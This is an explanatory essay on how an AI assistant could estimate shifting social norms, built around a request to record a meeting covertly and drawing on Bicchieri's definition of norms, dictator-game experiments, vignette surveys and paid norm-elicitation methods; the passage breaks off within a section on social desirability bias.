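# How an AI system could measure social norms that shift over time

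## Social norms and why an assistant has to estimate them

Social norms are the unwritten rules of a group, such as how much to tip, when to arrive at a dinner, and what one may say at a funeral. No authority enacts them, and they differ between groups and change over time, sometimes within a few years. Anthropologists, sociologists, economists and philosophers have long studied them, partly to explain how people cooperate and partly to explain why some harmful customs last. Norms now also matter in practice for AI assistants, which are systems that advise people or act for them. Assistants usually run on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. An assistant that drafts a condolence letter or declines an invitation for someone will do it badly without some estimate of what the recipients find acceptable.

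Suppose a user is about to join an online meeting with five colleagues and tells the assistant to record and transcribe the conversation without letting the others know. Should the assistant do it?

In some places the law settles whether the user may record secretly. Section 632 of the California Penal Code (2024) makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it, and a first offence can bring a fine of up to $2,500, imprisonment, or both. US federal law is less strict. Under the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), a private person who takes part in a conversation may record it, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. So if all six people are in states with no stricter rule, the user can lawfully record without telling the others, but that doesn't settle whether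 it would be a bad way to treat colleagues.

Even in California the answer depends in part on what people are used to. The statute does not cover a conversation whose participants "may reasonably expect" that someone may overhear or record it. If transcription software became so common that everybody expected it, a defendant could argue that fewer meetings are confidential. The lawyers Bleicher and Landis (2026) report in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that plaintiffs are still bringing wiretap claims over voice agents, meeting notetakers and built-in assistants.

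A general moral rule does not remove the need to estimate the norm either. If the assistant follows a rule never to help deceive anyone, it still has to judge whether silent recording would deceive the other five people, which depends on what they take for granted. *This meeting is being recorded. Did you know?* (2026), a Financial Times column reprinted in The Irish Times, describes its writer's former assumption that nobody was recording unless someone had mentioned it. Recording silently among people who assume this exploits a false belief, but it misleads no one in an office where every calendar invitation switches the recorder on. Some cases do not depend on the local norm. If the user wants the transcript for blackmail, the assistant should refuse whatever the office thinks, and an employee who secretly records a superior's threats may be justified even where everyone else asks before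 recording.

Announcing every recording is a good default for the assistant, since it takes only a sentence. But this user has asked it not to announce the recording, so the assistant has to judge whether the instruction is a routine convenience or an attempt to catch colleagues off guard. A fixed rule about recording also doesn't help with the next request, which may be to forward a colleague's private message or to copy in the manager.

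That leaves a question of fact about these particular people, and national figures are a poor guide to it. In July 2026 the law firm Kolmogorov Law commissioned a survey of 500 employed US adults, which appeared in KEYT's *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings*. Of the 167 respondents who had met an AI notetaker in a meeting, 34.7 per cent said someone had always asked their permission, 36.5 per cent said someone sometimes had, and 25.1 per cent said nobody ever had. The remaining few found out afterwards. The margin of error is about 7.6 points, so the survey shows little more than that practice is split. Blanche (2026), an AI ethicist, reports rarely meeting anyone who asks in *Should your AI notetaker be in the room?*. These sources describe what people do, but a norm also involves what people think one should do and what they believe others think.

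### Bicchieri's definition

The word "norm" can mean what most people do, what most people approve of, or what the statute book requires. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri proposed an influential way to keep these apart in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Let R be a rule of behaviour, S a type of situation and P a population. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P consists of people who meet two conditions:

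1. Contingency: the person knows that there is a rule R and that it covers situations of type S.
2. Conditional preference: the person prefers to follow R in such situations, provided that
   - (a) the person believes that enough members of P follow R in those situations (empirical expectations), and
   - (b) the person believes that enough members of P expect him or her to follow it (normative expectations), or, in a stronger variant, believes that they also want him or her to follow it and may punish or reward.

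Bicchieri calls these people conditional followers. The population follows the norm only when enough of them hold the expectations in (a) and (b) and therefore prefer to comply, so a norm can exist in a group that is not currently following it. How many people are "enough" varies from norm to norm. Each person also has a private threshold, and their conduct depends on whether they believe the group has reached it.

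An empirical expectation is a belief about what others do. A participant who has sat through fifty meetings in which the host asked before recording will expect the next host to ask. A normative expectation is a belief about what others think one should do. It is easy to confuse with a personal normative belief, which is the participant's own view of what one should do, whatever others think. The 2006 wording is somewhat ambiguous, because "they expect me to" can be a mere prediction. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, restated the condition as a belief that enough others think one *ought* to conform and may sanction those who do not.

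The preference is conditional because people would lose it if they no longer held the expectations. Bicchieri tests for this by imagining that the expectations have changed. Someone who tells the truth almost automatically might say, on reflection, that it would be stupid to keep doing so in a world of systematic liars. That person had a conditional preference for honesty all along, perhaps without noticing. People mostly follow norms without thinking, and Bicchieri offers the definition as a reconstruction for deriving predictions rather than a description of people's actual thoughts.

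A norm's reference group is the people whose conduct and approval matter for that norm. *Measuring Social Norms*, a set of lecture slides by Bicchieri, uses the term "reference network". For the recording request, the group could be the six participants, the department or the whole profession. The choice can change the answer, because a rule can be a norm in one population and not in another. For example, an outside client on the call may come from a firm where people still ask before recording.

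A sanction is any reaction that penalises a breach, from an awkward silence to exclusion from the group. A survey published by KEYT gives some idea of the range. Respondents imagined that a company kept recording them at work without asking. Of these, 29.2 per cent said they would complain to the company or its personnel department, 9.6 per cent would stop attending, and 14.2 per cent would do nothing. Nineteen per cent would speak to a lawyer, which goes beyond the informal penalties typical of a social norm. These are answers to a law firm's hypothetical question about a company, and people might give a colleague who did the same only a cold look.

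Bicchieri restricts the definition to what game theorists call mixed-motive situations, in which the parties' interests conflict but all could gain by cooperating. Covert recording fits reasonably well. Someone who records a conversation gets a searchable account of who promised what, but if everyone records, people become guarded and conversations get worse. The standard model of such situations is the prisoner's dilemma. In *The Rules We Live By*, two players who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two players who care only about the money end up with 1 each.

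A norm of cooperation changes what the players want. Those who hold the right expectations now rank mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, defecting alone third because it invites sanctions, and cooperating alone last. Each player does best by matching the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. If cooperating means asking before recording, an office can settle into everyone asking or nobody asking, and it can move from one to the other if enough people change their expectations.

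### Habits, conventions, laws and convictions

Several things besides a social norm can produce the same behaviour. We can distinguish a norm from these other causes by asking what people would do if their expectations of others changed.

Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a habit. Nearly everyone does it, and they would do it whether or not others did. Driving on the right is a convention, because it depends on what others do but not on what they approve of. If I expect oncoming traffic to keep to its right, I have every reason to keep to mine. Bicchieri therefore defines a convention by empirical expectations and a conditional preference alone. People have no temptation to break a convention, whereas following a social norm typically means giving something up.

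California's consent requirement is a law. The state enacted it and set the penalty, and it binds even people who have never heard of it. There seem to be many such people, since only 35 per cent of the workers in the Kolmogorov survey already knew that some states require every participant's consent. A soldier's refusal to harm prisoners is a personal moral conviction if the soldier would still refuse after learning that everyone else in the unit harms them. According to Bicchieri, "I did not pay my dues because nobody pays" is a reasonable excuse for not following a social norm, but almost no one would accept the same kind of excuse from a man who had killed prisoners. She grants that the line between social and moral norms is open to debate.

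A single act can have any of these sources. One colleague asks before recording out of habit, another because of the statute, a third from a conviction about privacy, and a fourth because people in the office do it and would think badly of someone who didn't. All four act the same way, but if the office's practices and attitudes change, only the fourth loses the reason for asking. Conduct that nobody engages in is even harder to interpret. If no one in a department ever records a meeting, the reason may be a strict prohibition or a lack of interest, and an observer has to find out what the department's members believe to tell which.

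### An office of 100 people

Suppose someone found that, in an office of 100 people, 70 record meetings without asking, though 60 privately think people should ask. On average, the employees guess that 25 of the 100 think people should ask.

| Figure | What it measures | What an assistant that went by this figure alone would do |
|---|---|---|
| 70 record without asking | Conduct | Record and say nothing, since most people do |
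| 60 think one should ask | Personal normative beliefs | Ask the others first, since most of them think it right |
| 25 is the average guess at how many think so | Normative expectations | Record and say nothing, since few people believe that their colleagues want to be asked |

The figures are compatible. Since 70 and 60 add up to 130 in an office of 100, at least 30 people must record without asking even though they think that one should ask. That is at least half of everyone who holds this view. Bicchieri predicts this behaviour, because she expects people to follow a normative expectation when it conflicts with their personal normative belief, and these employees believe that hardly anyone shares their view. They underestimate the number who do by 35, an error that psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

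The three figures measure different things, so it would be a mistake to decide in favor of recording because two of them support it and only one doesn't. The 70 helps predict whether the user would stand out by recording. The 25 helps predict whether colleagues will feel any pressure to ask, and the 60 estimates how many would privately think the user had done something wrong. An assistant needs to know which of these it has an estimate of before it can use the estimate.

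The data also lack employees' empirical expectations, which are their beliefs about how many people record without asking; the 70 counts only how many do. Their guesses may be close to 70 if the software displays a notice whenever it is recording, but may be far off if it runs unseen on one laptop. The average of 25 hides the spread, since everyone could have guessed 25, or half the office could have guessed 5 and the other half 45. Most importantly, nobody has asked the employees what they would do if they learned that 60 of their colleagues wanted to be asked and if they expected most colleagues to start asking. Without their answers, we do not know how many have a conditional preference, so we cannot say whether "ask before recording" is a norm that people in this office are not following or is not a norm there at all.

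Other definitions apply differently to the office. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood count a principle as a norm in a group when a significant proportion of members hold attitudes that support it and a significant proportion know that this is so. The office easily meets the first condition with 60 but probably fails the second, so it would have no norm of asking, whatever people's conditional preferences. Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, rejects any attempt to define norms by individuals' attitudes and preferences, with Bicchieri's theory as the main example. Even if Lawless is right about what norms fundamentally are, Bicchieri's definition has a practical advantage for an assistant, because it breaks a norm into parts that one can ask people about separately.

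### Out-of-date rules and bad norms

A rule that a model learned in training can be correct at the time and wrong by the time someone relies on it, because people go on using the model after the date its training text ends. Among users of Roam, a company that makes virtual-office software, the share of online calls that someone recorded rose from 9 per cent in mid-2024 to 12 per cent in January 2025 and 22 per cent in January 2026, according to a column in The Irish Times. Roam has only about 22,000 users, and its figures do not separate announced recordings from unannounced ones. But the columnist had also noticed the etiquette changing, and dated the shift to about six months before. A model that learned the etiquette of 2024, when recording without permission seemed odd or rude, might tell a user in 2026 that colleagues will be shocked, when they might not mind. Manners do not always loosen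 with time, so a model cannot correct for this by assuming that they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of smoking in public without asking permission, which used to be unremarkable and is now unacceptable, to show how abruptly an established pattern can change.

Even a current and accurate estimate of a norm gives no reason to think that the norm is good. Bicchieri uses the example of honour killing, in which relatives murder a woman who they believe has stained the family's name. In communities with such a code, the killers testify that their family, clan and village expected them to commit the murder, and a family that refuses faces ridicule and ostracism. These expectations and sanctions make it a social norm in the full sense. An assistant that estimated it correctly would have learned a fact about the community, but that fact would give it no reason to help.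 People easily conclude that something must be right because everyone does it, and Bicchieri describes this as an ingrained tendency based on nothing deeper than long habit. The same caution applies to milder cases. If managers in a firm secretly record their juniors, and everybody there expects it and thinks it proper, an assistant can report this accurately and still decline to start the recording, on grounds such as what the juniors stand to lose and whether they could safely object. The estimate would still be useful, because a junior who means to challenge the practice needs to know how many colleagues would oppose the challenge.

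## Which expectation counts when what people do and what they approve of differ

If everyone in an office asked before recording and thought it right to ask, an assistant could estimate either the practice or the opinion and give the same advice. The office of 100 is harder because what its employees do differs from what they think is right, and their expectations of one another may differ too.

Under Bicchieri's definition, a norm can exist even when people are not following it, so their current expectations alone are not enough to tell whether one exists. The table applies this to the rule "ask before recording".

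| Do employees expect others to ask? | Do they believe others think one should ask? | Is the rule a social norm? | What an assistant could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes, and people follow it, provided their preference depends on both beliefs | Colleagues will ask, and will probably think badly of a user who doesn't |
| Yes | No | People are not following it as a social norm, though it may be a convention or a custom | Silent recording would be unusual but would probably attract little blame |
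| No | Yes | It may exist without anyone following it | Many colleagues record silently, but that is no sign that they approve |
| No | No | Nobody is following it, though it could revive | Very little |

Even when both expectations are high, people may be acting on a moral conviction that does not depend on either expectation. If people expect others to ask but see no obligation to do so, asking may be a convention or a fashion. *Nudging with Care* (Bicchieri and Dimant, 2019) groups these as descriptive norms. Asking may also be a custom, which people follow because it meets their own needs, as when everyone opens an umbrella in the rain.

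People can approve of a rule and still expect others to break it, as with bribery. Bicchieri and Dimant imagine two communities whose members all believe that others disapprove of bribes. In one, bribes are rare, and in the other they are common. A norm against bribery exists in both, but people in the second may pay bribes because their compliance depends on what others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who studied the Ik, a hunter-gatherer people, during a famine. They hunted alone so that nobody could expect a share of the catch. An observer would have seen no sharing, but their effort to avoid having to share makes sense only if a norm of sharing still existed.

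When both expectations are low, an assistant has to distinguish between several explanations. Employees may never have thought about the rule, or they may know it and be ready to return to it if others did. The opposite rule may even be the norm, for instance if people consider it rude to hold up a meeting with questions about software. The assistant has to measure support for the opposite rule separately, because it can't be inferred from low support for the first.

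What counts as "high" or "low" also depends on the rule. Bicchieri observes that nearly everyone in a youth gang keeps its rules, whereas people readily tolerate a bride who does not wear white.

### What people do when the messages conflict

*Do the Right Thing* (Bicchieri and Xiao, 2009) tested which expectation people act on. It used the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. Some dictators first read that most other dictators had been fair, giving at least 40 per cent, or read that most had been selfish, giving 20 per cent or less. Others read a message about how most dictators thought one should divide the money, with the same two figures. A further set read conflicting messages, either that most dictators gave fairly but approved of selfishness, or that most gave selfishly but approved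 of fairness.

In *Dictator Game Giving*, Raihani and McAuliffe (2014) call the results "somewhat inconclusive". More dictators split the money fairly after a message about fairness than after one about selfishness, whether the message described what people did or what they approved of. But when the two kinds of message conflicted, the share of fair splits did not differ according to which one favoured fairness. If dictators had simply followed the message about what people did, many more of them should have split the money fairly when they read that fairness was common.

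The evidence for empirical expectations comes from a further analysis of what the dictators believed. Dictators who expected others to be fair were more likely to be fair themselves. Once Bicchieri and Xiao controlled for this expectation, beliefs about what others thought people should do had no significant effect. Bicchieri and Dimant later summarised the finding by saying that the empirical information "wins", a stronger claim than the comparison of messages supports.

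The experimenters controlled the messages but not the dictators' beliefs, and a belief can result from a choice as well as cause it. Someone who wants to keep the money has a motive to think that everybody keeps it. Bicchieri and Dimant found this distortion in an experiment with Silvia Sonderegger. Participants judged whether most people in an earlier group had lied about a private die roll, and some knew that they would soon be able to lie in the same way. Of those who knew, 62.8 per cent thought that most had lied, compared with 47.2 per cent of those who did not. Participants who instead judged whether most people approved of lying showed no such distortion. If the dictators' beliefs were distorted in the same way, their choices would match their empirical expectations more closely than their normative expectations, even if neither had much influence on what they chose.

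Raihani and McAuliffe's own experiment suggests the opposite. They recruited 1,200 people in the US online to play the dictator in a dictator game, deciding how to split one dollar with another person. Some read that most players gave at least 20 or at least 50 cents. Others read a suggestion that they give at least that much, and control groups read an irrelevant fact about the ages of online workers. Their statistical model implies the following rates of giving at least the target amount.

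| Target | Control group | Told what most players gave | Given a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | about 63% | about 65% | about 74% |
| 50 cents | about 39% | about 48% | about 63% |

The suggestion clearly raised giving at both targets. Neither of the smaller increases in the middle column was distinguishable from zero. But as Raihani and McAuliffe acknowledge, a suggestion that seems to come from the experimenter is closer to a request from an authority than to information about what peers think. Also, none of their players faced a conflict between the two kinds of message. The experiment is good evidence that telling people what they should do can change what they do, but weaker evidence about normative expectations in Bicchieri's sense.

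Field studies are divided as well. In a US forest, visitors were more likely to steal petrified wood if they saw a sign about how many past visitors had taken some, even though other signs prohibited it. In a littering study, people who saw someone drop litter in an already littered place were less likely to do the same if the existing litter had been swept into a pile. The pile was evidence that many people littered and that somebody disapproved, and the disapproval had more effect. Raihani and McAuliffe report the researchers' explanation that people follow whichever norm has their attention. That would also account for some of the disagreement between the experiments.

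Information about conduct has the further advantage that people infer approval from it. *Normative inference and ethical conservatism*, by Bicchieri, Čellárová and colleagues, describes an earlier study of such inferences by Bicchieri and Kuang. For good behaviour, people inferred "most approve of it" from "most do it" more readily than the reverse. For bad behaviour the pattern varied, and in about 45 per cent of cases the inference from conduct to approval was weaker. An assistant that tells a user "most of your colleagues record their calls" may therefore leave the impression that colleagues approve, which would be false in the office of 100. It can avoid this by giving both figures, or by adding that it has no estimate of approval.

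### Testing for a conditional preference

Each of these expectations matters for a particular rule only if people's preferences depend on it. To test this, a researcher can keep the situation the same, change what people expect of others, and see whether their choices change. The researcher can describe different expectations and ask people what they would do, or give them different information and watch what they do.

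Imagine asking the members of another office of 100 whether they would ask before recording under each combination of expectations.

| Kind of employee | Number | Most others ask and think one should | Most ask, few think one should | Few ask, most think one should | Few ask, few think one should |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whatever others do or think | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Asks if most others ask | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
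| Asks only if most others ask and think one should | 55 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never asks | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total who ask** | **100** | **90** | **35** | **15** | **15** |

The 55 have the preference that Bicchieri's definition requires. If they know the rule, and 55 people are enough, the office has a norm of asking even while only 15 people ask. Someone who counted only how many people ask would conclude that hardly anybody cared. Announcing that most people favour asking would achieve nothing by itself, because the 55 would still expect their colleagues to record silently.

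A correlation between beliefs and conduct can't replace this test. Suppose an office has a legal team of 50, who ask because a statute requires it, and a sales team of 50, who never ask. Everyone correctly expects their teammates to act as they do, so expectation and conduct match perfectly across all 100 people. But if the lawyers came to believe that their teammates had stopped asking, all 50 would still ask, because the statute would still apply. The correlation arises because the statute explains both the lawyers' conduct and their expectations. A correlation can also arise because people adjust their beliefs to suit what they intend to do, as the die-roll experiment shows.

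A missing correlation between expectations and behavior doesn't show that expectations have no effect. If all 100 people hold the same expectation and behave the same way, there is no variation to correlate, even if every one of them would stop asking as soon as others stopped.

Bicchieri and Dimant use child marriage to show why the preference needs measuring. If families marry off daughters early because others do and expect it, changing those expectations can change the practice. If they consider it a moral duty, learning that others have stopped will not change what they do. Other families may act on factual beliefs, for instance that an unmarried girl is at risk of rape, and changing the practice then requires addressing those beliefs. All these families might give the same answers to a survey about what their neighbours do.

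Both versions of the test have weaknesses. When people are asked what they would do, they may mispredict their own behaviour or give the answer that sounds best. If they are given real information instead, they may not believe it, and a message about what others do can also change their beliefs about what others approve of. Researchers can check for these last two problems by measuring both expectations after the message.

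### Norms as enforcement and as pattern completion

Bicchieri locates norms in people's beliefs and preferences, while legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and political scientist Barry Weingast start from what a community enforces. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which Hadfield co-wrote, summarises the view that a community classifies conduct as acceptable or unacceptable and its members maintain that classification by penalising breaches. Norms are the stable patterns, or equilibria, that result. Their content can be arbitrary, because group enforcement can stabilise almost any rule. The paper calls rules that don't affect anyone's material welfare "silly rules", and gives dress codes and greeting rituals as examples.

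An assistant built on this account would rely less on opinions and more on what happens after someone breaks a norm. In the office, it would look at how colleagues treated the last few people who recorded without asking. This evidence concerns real events, but it is hard to interpret because informal sanctions such as silence rarely show which rule the person broke. Wynn and colleagues found that language-model agents learn rules poorly from such signals. The most widely followed norms may also leave the fewest sanctions to observe, because people rarely break them.

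Bicchieri objects to explaining conformity by sanctions alone, because if people only weighed the penalty against the benefit of a breach, what others do would make no difference to them. One could test this by holding the penalty constant and varying how many others comply. But a defender of the enforcement account can reply that penalties don't stay constant in real life, and Bicchieri and Dimant note that punishment can become ineffective or irrelevant when many people misbehave. The accounts differ more clearly over rules that nobody enforces. Guests might write thank-you notes because they believe that other guests do and that hosts think they should. This can count as a social norm under the weaker form of Bicchieri's 2006 definition, even if no host has ever penalised a guest for not writing. It would be hard to call it a norm under the enforcement account.

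*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) departs further from Bicchieri. It models people as systems that predict how a pattern continues, much as language models do. On this account, a person in a meeting in effect works out what "a person such as I" does "in a situation such as this" and does it, without comparing outcomes. The theory does not start from preferences or rewards, but Leibo and colleagues argue that it still accounts for the main features of norms, including their arbitrariness, their dependence on context and the way people follow them automatically. They distinguish explicit norms, which they associate with adapting to the present context, from implicit norms, which they associate with long-term memory. Sanctions remain important. In the earlier *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative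 artificial intelligence* (2024), norms arise from conventional patterns of sanctioning.

Under this theory, an assistant would measure how people classify themselves and their situation. An employee might ask before recording when they see themselves as a manager in an appraisal but not when they see themselves as a friend catching up, even if their beliefs about what most colleagues do stay the same. A researcher would vary the role and the setting as well as the expectations, and treat a written recording policy separately from the habits people have picked up.

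The conditional-preference test cannot distinguish Leibo's theory from Bicchieri's. Telling people that their colleagues have stopped asking changes their expectations, but it also changes the context from which, in Leibo's theory, they complete a pattern, so both theories allow for a change in behaviour. Automatic behaviour does not distinguish the theories either, because Bicchieri agrees that people mostly follow norms as default rules, without thinking.

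Other critics also emphasize sanctions but do not adopt pattern completion. Kelly and Davis, in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, contrast Bicchieri's account with one that starts from the evolved psychological mechanisms by which people acquire and transmit norms. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* likewise refers to group rules that social sanctions and pressure typically keep in place. These disagreements give an assistant reason to collect several kinds of evidence. If employees say that colleagues would object to silent recording, but nobody has ever reacted to it, the assistant should be less confident than if the two kinds of evidence agreed.

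### Should an assistant follow normative expectations?

Knowing which expectation predicts conduct does not settle which one an assistant should act on. One argument for normative expectations has four premises:

1. An assistant that acts for a user also affects other people, and it should avoid treating them in ways they could fairly resent.
2. People can resent a breach even when breaches are common.
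3. Normative expectations are the best guide to what people would resent.
4. In most everyday matters an assistant has no better standard to go by.

If all four premises are true, an assistant should follow normative expectations when what people do differs from what they approve of. The second premise is plausible, since people who pay bribes may still object to bribery. But their objections may matter little once everyone pays bribes.

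The third premise is more doubtful. In the office of 100, 60 employees privately favour asking, but the average guess is that only 25 do. An assistant meant to avoid resentment would do better to use the first number. The second better predicts whether anyone will complain, since employees who think they are in a small minority are likely to keep quiet.

The expectations themselves still matter to some extent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brennan and his co-authors think that norms serve to make people accountable to one another, and it seems unfair to blame someone for breaking a standard that the group's members did not know they shared. This is a reason not to blame the user for recording silently, but it doesn't justify the assistant doing so when asking takes one sentence and most of those present would prefer it.

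Unjust norms are the main difficulty for the fourth premise. Normative expectations can support honour killing or discrimination against women and minorities, and in such cases almost any ordinary moral standard is better than the group's. The harm these norms do is not enough to end them. Bicchieri argues that a norm can persist even when most of its followers dislike it, because each sees the others comply and takes this for agreement. An assistant that always followed normative expectations would appear to be one more supporter of the norm.

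A norm can also be acceptable to most of a group but burden a few. Suppose 95 of 100 employees think that nobody should transcribe meetings, and a deaf colleague needs a transcript to take part. An average of normative expectations gives that colleague's view a weight of one in a hundred, although the colleague has far more at stake than anyone else. People may also follow the same rule for different reasons. Bicchieri and Dimant point out that many Muslim women wear a veil proudly as a sign of religious identity, while others in strict countries may wear it only because the penalties for not doing so are severe. A single figure for compliance or approval doesn't show these differences, so an assistant needs to know how views and burdens vary within the group.

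The measurement also depends on whose expectations the assistant counts. In work on sanitation in India, Bicchieri and her colleagues were surprised to find that people's reference group for their decisions was family and close friends, not neighbours. An assistant that assumed it was neighbours would have measured the wrong people's opinions. A vague description of the group also lets people choose a convenient one. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the trustee, who decides how much to return. Bicchieri and Dimant report that some trustees read that most earlier trustees had returned at least half. This message made them less generous when returning the money was expensive and the penalty for keeping it was weak. Bicchieri and Dimant think these trustees took the message to be about people for whom returning the money was cheap. By contrast, telling British family doctors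 that they prescribed more antibiotics than 80 per cent of doctors in their area reduced prescriptions, perhaps because the comparison left little room for excuses.

A deeper problem for the argument is that the reference group consists of the people who matter to whoever is deciding, whereas the first premise is about the people the decision affects. A sales team might all consider it normal to record clients secretly, and a salesperson might care only about the team's opinion, but the clients would still have reason to resent being recorded. An assistant should therefore estimate the expectations of the people it is about to affect, even if they are outside the user's reference group.

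Given these objections, an assistant should treat normative expectations as a presumption. If colleagues expect to be asked before a recording, the assistant has a reason to ask, and the reason is stronger when asking is little trouble for the user. The presumption gives way when the norm is seriously harmful, places a heavy burden on a few people, or leaves out the interests of people outside the group.

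### Conventional conduct in developers' documents

Anthropic included a default of this kind in the constitution it published for its AI assistant Claude in January 2026. It asks Claude to keep a very strong default towards conventional, expected behaviour, and especially towards respecting basic values that most people share, such as opposition to lying and exploitation and support for fairness and keeping commitments. Claude may reach unusual conclusions when it discusses ethics, but Anthropic wants it to treat a serious conflict with these values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong.

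In the 2025 text of its Model Spec, OpenAI instructed the assistant to generally present laws, social norms and differing cultural perspectives on contested moral questions without taking a side. The assistant was still to say plainly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. Here a norm is information for the user, whereas Anthropic's default concerns what the assistant itself does. Both companies revise these documents.

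"Expected" behaviour can mean what people predict others will do or what they think others should do, and in the office of 100 the two meanings lead to opposite actions. Anthropic's list of shared values narrows the choice, because recording people who assume nobody is recording comes close to deceiving them. But the list's reference group is most of humanity, which is too broad to show what six people in a particular meeting assume.

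## Asking people with vignettes and paid guesses

To find out what people assume in a particular kind of meeting, a researcher can ask them to judge a short description of one, which social scientists call a vignette. What the answers measure depends on which details the vignette includes and whether the researcher asks about respondents' own opinions or other people's.

### Varying the details of a meeting

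A factorial vignette survey shows which details of a situation affect people's opinions of it, which a single vignette can't do. The researcher picks several features that might matter, gives each two or more levels, and writes a version of the vignette for every combination of levels. Each respondent reads one version, chosen at random. The researcher then estimates each feature's effect by comparing the answers of people who read different levels of it.

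In every version of a hypothetical vignette, Dana hosts an online meeting and records it without telling the others. The versions differ in who attends, what the meeting is about, and what hosts at the firm usually do. Each of these has two options, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. The last column gives invented results for 800 respondents, with 100 reading each version.

| Version | Who attends | Subject | Usual practice at the firm | Respondents out of 100 who find the recording acceptable |
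|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colleagues only | Project schedule | Few hosts ask first | 72 |
| 2 | Colleagues only | Project schedule | Most hosts ask first | 36 |
| 3 | Colleagues only | A colleague's performance | Few hosts ask first | 44 |
| 4 | Colleagues only | A colleague's performance | Most hosts ask first | 20 |
| 5 | Colleagues and a client | Project schedule | Few hosts ask first | 32 |
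| 6 | Colleagues and a client | Project schedule | Most hosts ask first | 20 |
| 7 | Colleagues and a client | A colleague's performance | Few hosts ask first | 16 |
| 8 | Colleagues and a client | A colleague's performance | Most hosts ask first | 12 |

Versions 1 to 4 average 43 and versions 5 to 8 average 20, so a client's presence lowers acceptance by 23 points. By the same calculation, discussing someone's performance lowers it by 17 points (from 40 to 23), and a custom of asking first lowers it by 19 (from 41 to 22). Each comparison uses all 800 answers, so its margin of error is about 6 points. Comparing only versions 1 and 2 would use 200 answers and have a margin of about 13.

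Real meetings rarely allow such a clean comparison. If hosts usually ask before recording when a client is present, complaints about silent recording don't show whether people objected because of the client or because the host broke a custom. The survey varies the two features independently.

The averages can also hide how features combine. Among colleagues, the custom of asking lowers acceptance by 30 points, from 58 to 28. With a client present, it lowers acceptance by only 8 points, from 24 to 16. An assistant at this invented firm could give some weight to "few people here ask" in an internal meeting but very little when a client is on the call.

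A factorial survey can also test for a conditional preference if its vignettes vary both what most colleagues do and what they think one should do. The main practical limit is the number of versions, which doubles with each additional two-level feature. Ten such features would require 1,024 versions, and some of the combinations would make no sense.

The same eight versions work with different questions. "How appropriate do you think this is?" measures personal normative beliefs, and "How appropriate would most of your colleagues say this is?" measures normative expectations. Asking how many hosts would act as Dana did measures empirical expectations.

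A plain survey question about other people's opinions is cheap, but Görges and Nosenzo (2020) warn in *Measuring Social Norms in Economics* that respondents may report their own opinion instead to save effort. Respondents may also misreport others' opinions to justify themselves. Görges and Nosenzo give the example of someone who never wears a mask on the bus during a pandemic and says that others don't mind, despite knowing that they disapprove.

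Questions about sanctions can also fail in a cheap survey. Rónay, Pelsőci and Bollók (2025), in *Is Men's Skincare an Emerging Social Norm?*, gave unpaid vignette questions to a convenience sample of 217 people, mainly young adults in higher education. They concluded that a norm favouring skincare for men was emerging. But the answers about sanctions were too inconsistent to use, and showing that a norm is emerging takes repeated surveys.

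### Stating a view, then guessing other people's

Economists try to make guesses about other people more careful by paying for accuracy. Bicchieri and Xiao developed a two-step method for this in *Do the Right Thing*. Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental methods*, a review of ways to measure norms, describe the steps:

1. Respondents read about the dictator game and say, yes or no, whether they think the dictator should divide the money roughly equally. They earn nothing for this answer.
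2. They guess how many of the others said yes, and earn money if the guess matches the actual number.

The researcher can pay only for the guess, because she can check it against the number of people who stated the opinion but can't check whether they were sincere. In the office of 100, the opening question would produce the 60 and the paid question would produce the guesses that average 25. An employee would have to guess 60 to earn the money. A similar paid question about what colleagues actually do would add the empirical expectations missing from the office's data.

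Later researchers often replaced yes and no with four ratings, from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate", and paid people for guessing the most common one. In *Variations in the Two-Step Norm Elicitation Procedure*, Plaß tested whether the payment matters. In an online dictator game in the UK, respondents most often rated a fair share "very appropriate". Even when a correct guess earned 25 pence, only about 41 per cent guessed this rating, compared with 28 per cent when it earned nothing. This is modest evidence for paying, since each group had only about 110 people and the statistical test was one-sided.

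Asking about a single action can hide that people accept several. Plaß asked another 108 people about a fair share and a low one. Two-thirds expected others to find the fair share appropriate and the low share inappropriate, but 24 per cent expected them to find both appropriate. If Plaß had asked only about the fair share, these two groups would have given the same answer.

The method can also detect a norm where none exists. Suppose a survey asks which of three fonts a colleague should use for meeting minutes and makes everyone choose one. Most people may pick the word processor's default font, and most may guess correctly that others picked it. The results would look like a shared normative expectation, even though nobody minds which font a colleague uses. Letting respondents approve of several actions, or of none, makes this error less likely.

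#### Answers that make people look good

The opening answers are unpaid, so they are open to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. The bias can spread to the paid guesses. If the personnel department will read the office's answers, 20 employees who don't care about being asked might claim that they do, which would raise the count from 60 to 80. Even a colleague who knew those 20 answers were false would earn the money by guessing 80, so the paid guesses would repeat the error.

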